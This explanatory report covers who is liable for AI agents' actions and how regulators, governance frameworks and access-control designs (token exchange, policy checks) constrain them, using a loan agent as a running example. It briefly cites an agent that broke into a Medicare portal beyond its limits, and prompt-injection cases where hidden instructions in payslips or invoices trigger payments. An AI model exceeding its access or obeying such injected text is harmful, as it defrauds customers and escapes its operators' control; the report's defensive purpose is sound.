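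The guidance also says that a firm buying an agent should check before launch that the supplier has trained it to respect customers' rights. After launch, someone with suitable experience should regularly review what the agent does. If an agent that handles refunds keeps ignoring the shop's extended returns policy, for example, the firm should quickly correct the agent's prompts or workflow. Speed matters most when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

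The comparison with employees has a limit. An employee who causes harm may be personally liable too, and can usually explain afterwards what they were told to do. An agent has no money or legal personality, so it can't share the liability.

On 30 October 2026, the four UK regulators extended the same position to personal AI agents, which act for consumers, in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The statement covers how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* cites a press report that lists the relevant areas of law, including competition, data protection, payments and cyber security. The same press report quotes the statement as saying autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

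The regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November, and the DRCF (2026) published the letter. KBY Technologies, relying on two published accounts of the letter, says firms must meet their obligations before launch, including checking whether they need authorisation. They must also deal with fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading recommendations. Banks and telecoms firms that make deals with agent companies keep their duties to customers who act through an agent. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

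One agent can fall under several regulators. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) repeats the DRCF's example of a retail assistant that raises concerns for all four DRCF regulators. A UK version of the loan agent would concern at least the FCA and the ICO. Professional Adviser reported that the FCA also holds firms and their senior managers responsible.

### Air Canada's chatbot

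In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the difference, but the airline refused.

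In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

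The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement to a customer, which is simpler than an action with several contributors. The tribunal didn't have to consider whether the chatbot's supplier was at fault, because Moffatt had claimed only against the airline. A borrower in the payslip case could also claim only against the lender and leave it to pursue the others.

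### Workday and the liability of a supplier

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether people can also sue the supplier. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and says every employer rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination, although the jobs were at other companies.

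In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the claim to proceed. US discrimination law covers an employer's "agents", in the legal sense of people or firms to whom the employer delegates its functions. Lin found that the complaint adequately alleged that employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and turned others away. She distinguished Workday's software from a tool such as a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to apply its own criteria. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

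In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join. In July 2025 she confirmed that the collective action could include applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Neither order decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. A firm relying on the case should check for later rulings.

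The July 2024 ruling adds a possible defendant but does not excuse the employers. The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result in the SCHUFA case, where the credit agency became responsible for its score and the bank kept its own duties. In both cases, the supplier's legal exposure depended on how much of the decision its customers left to it. The payslip tool only reports a number, so the agent's builder looks more like Workday than the tool's supplier does.

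### Controllers and processors

Data protection law has a more developed way of dividing responsibility. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The agent is neither, because it is not a person or an organisation.

The lender is the controller for its loan decisions. If the builder runs the agent on its own servers, it is a processor, and the model developer and the payslip tool's supplier usually are too. If the builder only sells software that the lender runs, it handles no applicants' data and has neither role. The credit bureau is a separate controller because it decides what to record about people and how to score them.

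A firm's role depends on what it actually does, whatever the contract calls it. If the model developer used loan applications to improve its own models, it would be a controller for that use. Agents make a less obvious version of this problem likely. The controller is supposed to decide essential points such as which data to use and how long to keep it. If the builder's design leads the agent to read 24 months of account history, and nobody at the lender chose that period, the builder has in effect made the lender's decision. The lender can avoid this by setting the period in its written instructions and having the tool enforce it.

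Heaton (2026) writes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that responsibility under UK data protection law sits with the business using the agent and mostly not with the company that built it. That is a fair starting point, but processors have their own duties to follow the controller's instructions and keep the data secure, and they can be fined for failing to.

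Someone who suffers damage can claim the whole amount from any controller or processor responsible for any part of it, without having to work out how much each one contributed. The firm that pays can then recover the others' shares.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, but Article 25 can move them to another firm. A deployer becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

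- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A lender that buys a loan agent and presents it to applicants as "Anna from QuickLoan" may have put its own name on the system without meaning to. The Act leaves room for a contract that allocates the duties differently in this case, although it's unclear how far an authority would accept one. Connecting a new tool could be a substantial modification if the original provider had not planned for it.

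The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it normally has to give the new provider information and technical access. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A lender that turns a general office agent into a loan agent could therefore have to produce full technical documentation for software whose maker has no obligation to help.

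Suppliers further up the chain have narrower duties. A company that supplies a tool or component for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the provider on the information and access the provider needs, unless it offers the tool under a free and open-source licence. The agreement could sensibly require notice of changes to a payslip tool's output. The model developer must give documentation to firms that build on its model. A firm that fine-tunes the model takes on the developer's duties only if it makes a large change. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for this: fine-tuning that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which few lenders could afford.

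### Software as a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The manufacturer of the whole agent can be liable, and so can the maker of a defective component, such as the model or a connected service. A firm that substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls.

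The hardest part of a claim about software is usually proving it, and the directive makes that easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. A builder that deletes its agent's traces after a week may find it harder to defend itself.

But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Someone may have a claim if an agent tidying their cloud storage destroys the only copies of their family photographs. The directive doesn't cover a wrongly refused loan, an unaffordable debt or discrimination, so it would not help the borrower in the payslip case.

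The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people prove fault in claims against AI developers and users. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over bad loan decisions therefore still depend on data protection law, consumer credit law and each country's general liability rules.

### What a contract can shift

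Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers*, a law firm's note on the CMA guidance, recommends thorough testing before purchase and contractual protections, because the deployer stays responsible when someone else supplies, trains or hosts the agent. Ashurst likewise advises firms to map their supply chains and allocate responsibility clearly. Such a contract mostly decides who pays whom after the customer or the regulator has dealt with the lender:

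| Cost or duty | What a contract can do |
|---|---|
| Fine for breaking consumer or data protection law | Can't change which firm the regulator fines; a promise to reimburse the fine may be unenforceable |
| Compensation under data protection law | Can't limit the person's claim; can settle how the firms share the cost |
| Compensation for a defective product | Can't exclude or limit the injured person's claim; can let the firm that pays recover from a supplier |
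| Losses on bad loans | Can pass them to a supplier, up to any agreed cap |
| Access to logs and notice of changes | Can create rights that the lender would otherwise lack |

Liability caps can greatly reduce what the lender recovers. Suppose the lender pays the builder €60,000 a year and the contract limits the builder's liability to one year's fees. If the payslip fault led to €150,000 in unpaid loans, the lender would recover at most €60,000 and bear the other €90,000. A small tool supplier might not be able to pay even the capped amount.

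The last row is the easiest for a lender to undervalue. The lender could have avoided the whole loss with two weeks' notice of the changed field and the right to stay on the old version until it had rerun its tests. A large model developer may refuse to negotiate such terms with a small lender, which would then have to add its own check on incomes.

### Does the law leave gaps?

UK regulators hold that existing law already covers agents, and the DRCF paper rules out "my agent did it" as a defence. There is a strong case for holding the deployer responsible, since it chose to use the agent, profits from it and can switch it off. This gives customers one firm to claim against and gives that firm a reason to choose suppliers carefully. New rules could weaken this accountability if they let a deployer argue that the developer is responsible for any agent above some level of autonomy.

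Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, accepts most of this but points out that regulators admit some cases are at the edge of the law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) goes further, calling liability to consumers "wide open". That overstates the uncertainty for a firm dealing with its own customers, as the Air Canada decision suggests, but is closer to the truth for personal agents. If a customer's agent borrows more than the customer authorised, the customer, the agent's developer and the lender can each reasonably argue that another of them should bear the loss.

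Critics of the present rules also object that people who had little control can be held responsible. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) takes its title from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Companies increasingly name one employee as each agent's owner, and that employee may be unable to inspect or stop the system they approved. The firm remains liable whoever it blames, so this is an internal problem. The lender could reduce the problem by giving the named owner the authority to halt the agent and the time to read its traces. SmarterArticles also describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever controls the agent.

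Other proposals are meant to make the responsible firm easier to find. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), suggest giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that other parties can check, with information such as its incident history. A registration scheme would require developers or deployers to list their agents with an authority. The AI Act already has a public database for high-risk systems, but each entry describes a product, so a website's operator couldn't use it to identify which firm's copy had just filled in a form.

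Some evidence suggests that websites struggle to identify who is behind an agent. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures from Arkose Labs, a company that sells protection against bots. In 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate, the website got no verified information about the agent's identity or the person or firm behind it. In a separate Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. Arkose has a commercial interest in such numbers, and its own software decided which sessions were legitimate. But even if the share of unverified sessions were much lower, many websites would still be unable to tell whose agent they had dealt with.

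Identifiers would help most with well-behaved agents. A lender could use one to check whose agent had submitted an application. If the identifier also carried the customer's instructions, the lender could reject a request above the customer's limit. Fraudsters would omit the identifier or steal one. An agent that broke into a server, as OpenAI's did with the Medicare portal, might also omit it, unless its developer's systems attached it to all of the agent's traffic.

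An identifier would not have settled the payslip case either, because everyone already knew which four firms were involved. The firms would dispute whose mistake mattered most, and the answer depends on records of the tool's output, the version in use and the tests each firm had run. A legal duty to keep these records and share them along the chain would help resolve such disputes more than a register would. The AI Act imposes part of this duty for high-risk systems, but for an agent that pays invoices, the firms have to write the duty into their contracts.

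## What do the frameworks written for AI and agents recommend?

A firm that has to write its own rules for an agent, in a contract or an internal policy, can borrow from several governance frameworks, which are published sets of recommended practices and are usually voluntary. Singapore and a group of six security agencies have each issued one specifically for agents. The US standards agency NIST has several projects on agents, most at an early stage.

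### Singapore's four dimensions

Singapore published the first version of its framework in January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that regulates telecoms and media there, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It has four "dimensions":

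- *Assess and bound the risks upfront.* The firm judges how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, then limits the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan.
- *Make humans meaningfully accountable.* The firm divides responsibilities among its teams and suppliers, decides which actions need a person's approval, and checks that the approvers are paying attention.
- *Implement technical controls and processes.* The firm tests the agent's whole workflow, introduces it gradually, monitors it and reviews changes.
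- *Enable end-user responsibility.* The firm tells users what the agent can do and whom to contact if it fails. It also trains employees so that they can still do the work without it.

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over instructions in a prompt. It also advises firms not to give an agent more rights than the person who authorises it, and to record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. Those two rules would deal with the employee who uses an agent's broader account to look up card numbers.

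IMDA suggests requiring approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and counts payments as irreversible. It also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the lender has some discretion, although on a strict reading a loan officer would have to approve every loan the agent pays out. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

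### Sorting tasks by risk

Companies contributed case studies to the framework. One comes from Dayos, a Singapore automation company that replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. It scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put tickets into three tiers:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
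|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolves the ticket once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Failed API connections, corrections to accounting categories | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing; people do the work |

Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year.

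The method is easy to copy, but the scores depend on what a firm means by "reversible". Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. Yet an attacker who gets someone else's password reset can copy files within minutes, and a later audit can't undo that. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help if the user is the attacker. Similarly, the lender can reverse a refusal a week later, but by then the applicant may have missed a rent payment.

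Another case study, from OCBC group's Bank of Singapore, is closer to the loan agent. The bank's agents read clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and draft a memo on where the clients' wealth came from. They make no credit, onboarding or risk decisions. Staff check the work after the agents assess the income documents and again at the end. A similar check at the lender could have caught the annual income figure the loan agent mistook for a monthly one, but it would also have taken up much of the time the agent saves.

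### The six agencies' advice

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for those who develop, sell and operate agents. The Directorate produced it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

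The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and say that simplifying or dropping a repetitive task may be safer than giving it to an agent. Taken literally, this advice rules out the loan agent, which reads people's account histories and pays out money. But the agencies also explain how to approve high-stakes actions, and they conclude by advising organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. The restriction is probably meant for the present, while security practices and standards are immature.

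In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's rights, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under the agent's identity.

Several of the agencies' recommendations would make this attack harder:

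- give each agent its own cryptographic identity, list it in a registry, and refuse access to any agent that isn't listed;
- replace long-lived keys with credentials that expire when the task ends;
- check permissions at every request;
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs;
- have designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval;
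- keep a way to return to an earlier version that worked.

The agencies also recommend having agents check one another's outputs, as one safeguard among several. Like splitting the loan agent in two, this adds little if the agents share a model. The agencies concede that gaps in evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols, and to research agents' identity and security. The initiative is a programme of work that will produce voluntary guidelines, so a firm can't comply with it yet.

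In the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. This concept paper consists mostly of questions. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*, lists some of them, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last beyond one task, and how to issue and revoke keys. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

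NIST has followed up with blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, a vendor's summary of an August post, reduces the problem to four questions: which agent or person took an action, whose permissions they used, when those permissions expire, and what proof will exist afterwards. The lender could use these questions to test its own logs, where an entry that reads "loan agent" barely identifies who or what acted.

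NIST is also planning control overlays, which select and adapt controls for a particular use from SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. NIST's 20 October update to the list included no draft of either, and the only outline was for predictive AI, such as a credit score. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has a standard set of moderate-level security controls. If NIST assumes the same for the agent overlays, a small lender may have to do a lot of ordinary security work first.

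In the title, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, not a more capable kind of system. An executive order of 29 September directed US federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The most concrete document since the summer is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparing technical controls to informing the government. The practices include collecting evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but may also apply to firms that deploy them.

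The document defines a "control incident" as significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal fits this definition. The lender's incident plan needs a broader one that also covers attacks, such as when an attacker hides instructions in a payslip and the loan agent makes a payment because of them.

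NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update the agency's general incident response guidelines and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the work. NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them on 9 November, which is open for comment until 18 December.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Two older frameworks deal with AI in general. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in 2023. It groups its recommendations under four functions:

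- *Govern*: set policies and responsibilities.
- *Map*: describe the system's purpose and whom it could affect.
- *Measure*: test and monitor it for the risks that mapping identified.
- *Manage*: decide which risks to reduce or accept, and respond when something goes wrong.

For the loan agent, mapping would identify wrongly refused applicants, and measuring would include testing whether the agent refuses some groups more often than others. The AI RMF is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it.

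ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, requires an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which ones apply and justifies any exclusions in a statement of applicability. A certification body can then audit the organisation and issue a certificate, usually for three years with annual checks.

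An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system within a stated scope. It doesn't show that a particular agent is accurate, secure or lawful. A software company could be certified for one division while another division builds the loan agent. So the lender should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, just as it should check what a SOC 2 report leaves out. Certification also doesn't create a presumption that a system complies with the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

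### OWASP's ten threats

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the six agencies include in their further reading, names ten threats:

1. Someone redirects the agent's goal, for example through an uploaded document.
2. The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
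3. The agent, or someone using it, exploits excessive or borrowed privileges.
4. A tool, model or other component from a supplier is compromised.
5. The agent runs code that nobody intended it to run.
6. Someone plants false information in the agent's memory or context.
7. Agents communicate over channels that others can read or fake.
8. One error spreads through connected systems.
9. People trust the agent too much and approve something harmful.
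10. An agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully.

OWASP's list suggests defences, but it creates no duties and firms cannot be certified against it. A firm can note which threats apply and name a control for each. The loan agent has no tool for running code, so the lender could set aside the fifth threat after checking that none of its suppliers' components adds one. The list is about security, so a loan agent that resists all ten threats could still refuse people unfairly.

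### Where the frameworks agree and differ

| | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Minimum tools and data; no more rights than the person who authorises the agent | Minimum rights; temporary credentials; a check at every request | Agent overlays planned |
| Agent identity | Unique and verifiable; tied to a person, department or supervising agent; centrally catalogued | Own cryptographic keys; registry of permitted agents | Concept paper asks what an identity should contain and how long it should last |
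| Human approval | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions; audit the approvers | Before high-impact actions; designers or operators decide which | AI RMF: define and document human oversight |
| Logging | Log each step, with priority for high-risk actions; prevent deletion of failures | Log prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning and actions; keep agents from altering logs | *Key Practices*: collect, retain and analyse evidence |
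| Shutdown or retirement | Be able to take agents offline; remove unused identities | Stop and ask a person when uncertain; return to a working version | AI RMF: be able to deactivate systems; retire them safely |

ISO/IEC 42001 is less specific on most of these points. For example, it requires an organisation to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use.

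IMDA and the six agencies agree on the basic design, in which each agent has its own identity and few access rights, a person approves the most consequential actions, and the agent can't erase its own record. They disagree about which work is suitable for agents. IMDA lets a firm go ahead if it judges the remaining risk tolerable, so the lender could cite IMDA's framework in support of its loan agent but would struggle to cite the agencies' guidance.

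The agencies want comprehensive logs that include the model's internal reasoning, while IMDA tells firms to decide first what they will use the logs for. IMDA's approach is easier to combine with data minimisation, since a log of everything would contain copies of applicants' payslips. But the lender can't investigate a prompt injection if it has discarded the text that caused it. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

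Both agent frameworks are weak on retiring agents. IMDA recommends removing identities that the firm no longer needs, and the agencies recommend comparing the registry with the agents that are running. Neither covers what to do with a retired agent's memory or unfinished tasks. If the lender replaces its loan agent, it should cancel the old agent's key to the credit bureau, pass open applications to a loan officer, and keep the traces for as long as the law requires.

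### Thresholds are left to the firm

IMDA and the six agencies don't specify how large a payment has to be before a person must approve it, what error rate is acceptable, how many test runs are enough, or how long to keep logs. The AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and OWASP's list don't either. IMDA warns that approvers who rarely overrule an agent may be rubber-stamping its proposals, but gives no figure for "rarely". Some binding rules are more exact. The AI Act and PCI DSS, for example, specify how long to keep logs.

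Leaving out payment limits makes sense because a limit of €5,000, for example, would stop most of a manufacturer's payments to suppliers but none of the lender's loans. However, each firm then has to work out its own limits, and a careless firm can choose convenient ones.

Suppose the lender pays out 200 loans a day and its officers can properly review 40. Reviewing the 40 largest would cover the most money, but fraudsters would soon learn to ask for less. The lender could instead review the 30 largest and pick 10 at random from the other 170. Each smaller loan would then have about a 6% chance of review. If a gang submitted 20 small fraudulent applications on different days, officers would have about a 70% chance of reviewing at least one.

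### Is voluntary guidance enough?

Voluntary guidance can change quickly. IMDA revised its framework within about four months and added practical examples from companies, while the European standards bodies are still writing most of the standards that the AI Act relies on. Guidance can also cover agents that the law largely does not, such as one that pays a manufacturer's invoices.

NIST's guidance can also acquire legal or commercial force. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's standards for agents could influence procurement requirements and the actions of financial supervisors. Texas's 2025 AI law already offers firms a defence if they discover a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

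Nobody has to follow these recommendations. NIST tells organisations that they may use as many or as few of its suggestions as apply to them. A firm can adopt the easy parts, skip human approval, and still tell customers that it uses a NIST framework. In an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices include coordinating with affected parties, but because they are voluntary, OpenAI could still have waited until September to tell Services Australia even if they had existed in June.

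The objection is persuasive for firms that don't want to spend money on controls. Guidance is more useful to a firm that wants to control its agents and needs to know how, or to a customer deciding what to demand from a supplier. But much of IMDA's framework lists things that organisations "should consider", so a contract that only required the loan agent's builder to follow it would give the lender little to enforce. The lender would do better to copy individual recommendations, such as a separate credential for each agent, into the contract and add its own numbers.

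## How are an agent's permissions limited and its actions checked?

Each agent needs its own credential before the other technical limits can work. The lender's payment system can't restrict the loan agent if it can't distinguish the agent from employees and other programs. Once the agent has its own credential, the lender can give it narrow permissions and have software check each tool call before it runs.

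### An account of its own

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns against giving an agent somebody's password or a long-lived API key, even though that is the quickest way to get it working. A shared password makes it hard to tell who did what. An API key works for anyone who copies it, and people often leave copies in configuration files and logs. Like the six agencies, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it.

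The loan agent's account record would name its owner at the lender, its purpose, its model version and its five tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, proposes four states for such an account: registered, active, suspended and retired. The lender would keep a retired agent's record so that it could still trace the agent's past actions.

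An agent has to prove its identity before it can get a credential. Because it has no credential to prove this with yet, the platform running the agent usually confirms its identity. SPIFFE, one of the standards Booth and colleagues are considering for NIST's project, provides a way to issue cryptographic identities to running programs. Such an identity should prove only which program is running. A separate system then decides whether to give that program permission for a particular job.

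This works only for agents the firm knows about. If a loan officer connects a personal assistant to the customer database with the officer's own password, the lender has an agent it can't list or suspend. Surapani and colleagues point out that a burdensome approval process encourages this, so registering an agent should be easier than getting around the rules.

### How a user passes authority to an agent

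OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a person without having their password. An authorisation server gives the program a temporary credential called an access token. The token's scope is the set of actions it allows, such as reading income figures.

Suppose a loan officer asks the loan agent to recheck an applicant's income. The lender can use token exchange, an extension of OAuth that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define:

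1. The officer signs in and receives a token that identifies the officer.
2. The lender's software sends this token to the authorisation server, along with the agent's own credential, and asks for access to the account database.
3. The server checks both, decides whether this agent may act for this officer, and issues a new token with a narrower scope and a short life.
4. The software presents the new token to the database, which checks it and returns the income figures.

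The new token might contain the following, with the expiry time written out for readability:

```
{
  "sub":   "officer-114",
  "act":   { "sub": "loan-agent" },
  "aud":   "account-database",
  "scope": "income.read",
  "exp":   "14:06:00"
}
```

The token's "sub" field names the officer, and its "act" field names the agent acting for the officer. If the token named only the officer, the agent would be impersonating the officer, and the database would not distinguish between them. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often do impersonate their users, for example by operating a website through the user's browser.

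The "aud" field limits the token to one system. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens meant for other systems and forbids them from passing a token on. So a payslip tool that received a token couldn't use it to order a payment. But the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a tool can follow the standard without this protection.

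A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token. One example token from Jones and colleagues is valid for a minute. A short lifetime also helps when the lender withdraws permission, because cancelling the officer's original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens the server has already issued in exchange for it.

When an applicant's form starts the task and no employee takes part, the agent has no officer to act for, so the lender has to give the permission to the agent itself. The lender should limit that permission to the one application.

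### When an agent can do more than its user

An employee who isn't allowed to see card numbers could get one by asking an agent whose account can read them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The loan agent would have this problem if it could read every customer's record while working for loan officers who may view only their own branch's records.

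An outsider can exploit the same weakness. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment system receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

A firm can limit an agent to what every relevant permission allows. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calculates an agent's authority as an intersection of conditions, including that the user who delegates the task is authorised for the data. Suppose a loan officer may read and edit one branch's records, the agent's own permissions let it read anyone's income, and the task concerns customer 212 of that branch. For this task, the agent may read only customer 212's income.

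By default, commercial platforms don't necessarily limit an agent to what its user delegated. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform that runs each agent under a role with set permissions. The platform checks permissions on every call, but the role doesn't identify the person the agent is working for. If the agent calls a second agent, it uses the role's permissions rather than a narrower version of what the user delegated.

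Tokens can also omit details of what the user approved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a token that allows sending any mail. The mail service would accept this token even if the agent sent the summary to Bob. The lender would have the same problem if it approved a payment of €3,000 to a verified account but issued a token that allowed payments in general. Rich Authorization Requests, a published OAuth extension, can put details such as the amount in the token, but the payment system still has to check them.

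A list of scopes also does not restrict how an agent combines them. For example, *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that a token for reading documents and sending email does not forbid emailing a confidential document to an outsider. The paper also notes that token exchange can record a chain of agents without narrowing the permission at each step. The token exchange standard requires the receiving system to ignore earlier agents in the chain when it decides on access.

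### How narrow can the permissions be?

Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody knows in advance what the agent will need. Booth and colleagues list this among NIST's open questions, and NIST has not yet published an answer. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) offers a summary of the comments received and is still asking for more.

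Zhou and Zhang suggest looking at the agent's plan before its permissions. The loan agent could check an applicant's income from three months of salary payments, or it could send the whole account history to an outside analysis service. A system that grants whatever permissions a plan needs would let the agent share the history, even though the task doesn't require it. The lender should have the agent look for a plan that works within its existing permissions, and treat any request for more as a separate decision.

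The agent may need to find out what is available before it can choose a plan. Zhou and Zhang propose first granting it limited access for this purpose. For example, the loan agent might see which months of history are available before it gets permission to read any transactions.

### What a policy check does

A policy check runs after the model proposes a call and before any software carries it out. The check receives the identity of the agent and of the user, if there is one, along with the tool and its arguments. It may also receive the earlier steps of the task and facts from the firm's records. It then allows, blocks or holds the call.

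Here is a rule for the loan agent's payment tool. It is in simplified code rather than a real policy language, and the software applies the first line that matches:

```
when the agent calls pay_loan:

  block  if amount > 5000
  block  if payee is not the applicant's verified account
  block  if this task has no valid bureau result for the applicant
  hold   if the payslip was unreadable      -> ask a loan officer
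  allow  otherwise
```

The third line stops the agent from paying based on a payslip when the bureau's API is down. It must require a valid result because a call to the bureau may return only an error message. The facts it checks must also come from the lender's records. If the model itself filled in a "bureau result received" field, anyone who deceived the model could also get past the rule.

The software can stop a payment without ending the task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes blocking, which ends the task, from "steering", in which the software pauses the task, gives the agent a hint or asks a person. The lender could change the third line to a hold, with an instruction for the agent to try the bureau again in ten minutes.

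Putting the same five lines in the model's instructions would make bad payments less likely, but nothing would stop one if the model proposed it. If the instructions fail against one in 100 fraudulent payslips, and each failure is independent, a gang that submits 100 has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The policy check would return the same result for the same facts every time.

Training has a similar limit. Surapani and colleagues recommend, as a first filter, training models to give untrusted text less weight. But this doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse, and it leaves no record of a decision checked against a rule.

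### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a check:

| Where it runs | What it can take into account | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | Calls that reach a tool by another route |
| In the software that runs the agent | The task, its earlier steps and the agents involved | Agents that run on other software |
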